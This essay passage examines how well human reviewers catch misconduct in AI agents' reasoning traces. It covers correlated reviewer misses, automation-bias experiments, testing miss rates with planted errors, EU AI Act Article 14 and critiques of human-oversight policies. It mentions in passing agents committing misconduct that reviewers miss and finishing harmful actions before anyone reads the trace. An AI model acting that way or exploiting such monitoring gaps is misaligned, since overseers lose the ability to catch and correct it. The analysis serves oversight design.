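If the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 0.16 + 0.12, or 28%, of the errors. The second reader then removes 12 percentage points of misses, instead of the 24 removed when misses are independent.

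Readers don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reader misses 75% of them. Each reader then misses 40% of all errors, and two readers working separately will both miss about 28%.

A developer that reads only a sample should usually give the second reader different traces. At a correlation of 0.5, having both people read the same 1% raises the chance of catching a single episode from 0.42% to 0.50%, while having each read a different 1% raises it to 0.84%. Having two people read the same trace makes more sense when someone must read it anyway, such as a trace from an agent with access to dangerous systems.

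In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps in supervising an automated aid. They had 48 students working alone and 48 pairs fly the same simulation they had used to compare students with and without an aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems.

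The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals on either kind of error. Across pairs and individuals together, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, according to Skitka's report to NASA. If both members of a pair had watched independently, and as well as a student alone, the pairs should have missed at least one fewer event than the individuals. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference of that size, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an event.

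One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do and could not press the buttons themselves. Two trace reviewers who read separately and record their verdicts before comparing them might do better than these pairs, but they would still tend to miss the same hard errors.

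### What planted errors can prove

Suppose a developer plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch them all. Their true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. The chance of catching all 100 is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when m is 2.95%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%.

If a reader misses none of the planted errors, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 planted errors without a miss, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss among the original 100 would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

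Keeping errors realistically rare makes such a test slow. At one planted error per 100 traces, reviewers would have to read 10,000 traces to encounter 100 errors, which would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes per trace. A higher error rate would make the test faster, but it would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss targets more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

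The limit also applies only to the kinds of errors the developer planted. Suppose 70% of real misconduct resembles the planted errors, and reviewers miss 3% of it but 60% of the rest. They would then miss about 20% of all misconduct, nearly seven times the figure in the safety argument.

The chance of catching a bad episode depends on how often episodes leave a visible sign, how many traces reviewers read, and how often reviewers spot the problems they see. If 70% of bad episodes leave a sign, reviewers who read 1% of traces and miss 3% of visible problems would catch a single bad episode about 0.7% of the time. The developer can test more of the process by planting bad traces before the sampling or machine monitoring, instead of giving them straight to reviewers. It would still have to guess how much real misconduct leaves a sign.

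A safety argument can reasonably count on readers to find visible misconduct that happens often. To guard against a single serious act, it should rely mainly on measures that work even if nobody notices anything in the trace, such as denying the agent the access it would need.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

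Article 14 does not mention reasoning traces. Whether it applies depends largely on the system's purpose, so it would cover many tools that rank job applicants but probably not an ordinary coding agent.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties under the Act, the Commission's draft guidelines say that adding a person who can't overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class.

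The Act also requires providers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. The crew experiment suggests that such awareness might reduce some errors but not others. Students trained about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions, but the training did not reduce errors of omission. Telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one, made no significant difference to either kind of error.

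Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may try to meet this duty just by giving notice. They argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires measures that actually reduce the bias. They point out that the Act puts the duty on the provider, while the organisation using the system controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. A separate article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes making overseers aware of automation bias, although the article does not include this requirement explicitly.

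A breach would be hard to prove, because one bad decision rarely shows that an overseer relied too much on the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check the records for suspiciously quick decisions. Decision speed could mislead a court, though, because reading time did not distinguish the mathematicians from the students who accepted false proofs.

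They also worry that providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to override the system too often. Overseers would then override more readily without getting better at telling errors from correct outputs (in signal detection terms, a more lenient criterion with no gain in sensitivity). A regulator that counted only missed errors would reward this, so it would need to count false alarms too.

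For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks should reduce social loafing, but two people may still find the same wrong match convincing.

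Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk systems | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
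| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. An agency can therefore use the human check to justify adopting a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have to reject, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

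Suppose, for example, that an agency's staff wrongly refuse 5% of valid benefit claims, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%. The agency would have no good reason to use the algorithm alone. It then adds an official to review every refusal, assumes that the official will correct 60% of the wrong ones, and expects an error rate of 4%. If the official corrects only 30%, the rate is 7%. Claimants are then worse off than before, because the agency adopted the algorithm expecting human oversight to catch more of its errors.

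One reply is that the agency could have tested the official first. In this example, the algorithm is an improvement only if the official corrects more than half of the wrong refusals. An official who corrects 30% would be very unlikely to correct 50 of 100 planted errors, so a fairly small test would expose the problem.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist takes little effort, but it can record that oversight exists without showing that it works. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers employers a list of questions about Article 14, including whether overseers are trained well enough to recognise the risks. An employer could answer yes and still have reviewers who miss 40% of errors.

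In a direct test, researchers would record whether overseers detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly while monitoring a system for a set time. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this requires expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the test. They suggest using a checklist first and testing people directly when its results are unclear. That seems too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether people detect errors.

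Another reply is that organisations can design oversight better. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having an overseer is not enough. They recommend at least three layers: people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. A sample of traces is most useful for finding patterns. But Gaube and colleagues share part of Green's concern. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

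Green also wants evidence. He proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the planned human oversight before adopting them, and that the public then get a chance to review and approve the decision. He and his critics differ less about testing than about what should happen when nobody has good evidence that oversight works. Green would make the agency prove its case first. Langer and colleagues also worry about burdening organisations, especially small businesses, although they accept that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Green's position is stronger when the human check is the main reason for calling a system safe, because the people the system might harm usually cannot test the overseer themselves.

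Testing is also difficult when people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so an overseer should flag the result. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so the employer might reasonably decide the process was fair anyway. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate the overseer's hit rate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the forms of human involvement in AI, says nobody has an objective standard for "safe enough" either.

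An AI agent may finish a harmful action before anyone reads its trace. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough, Article 14 would require providers of high-risk agents to build in oversight that begins before the agent acts. For example, a provider could make the agent wait for approval before any payment above a set limit. A person could then stop a harmful payment, but could also approve it without reading the request properly.
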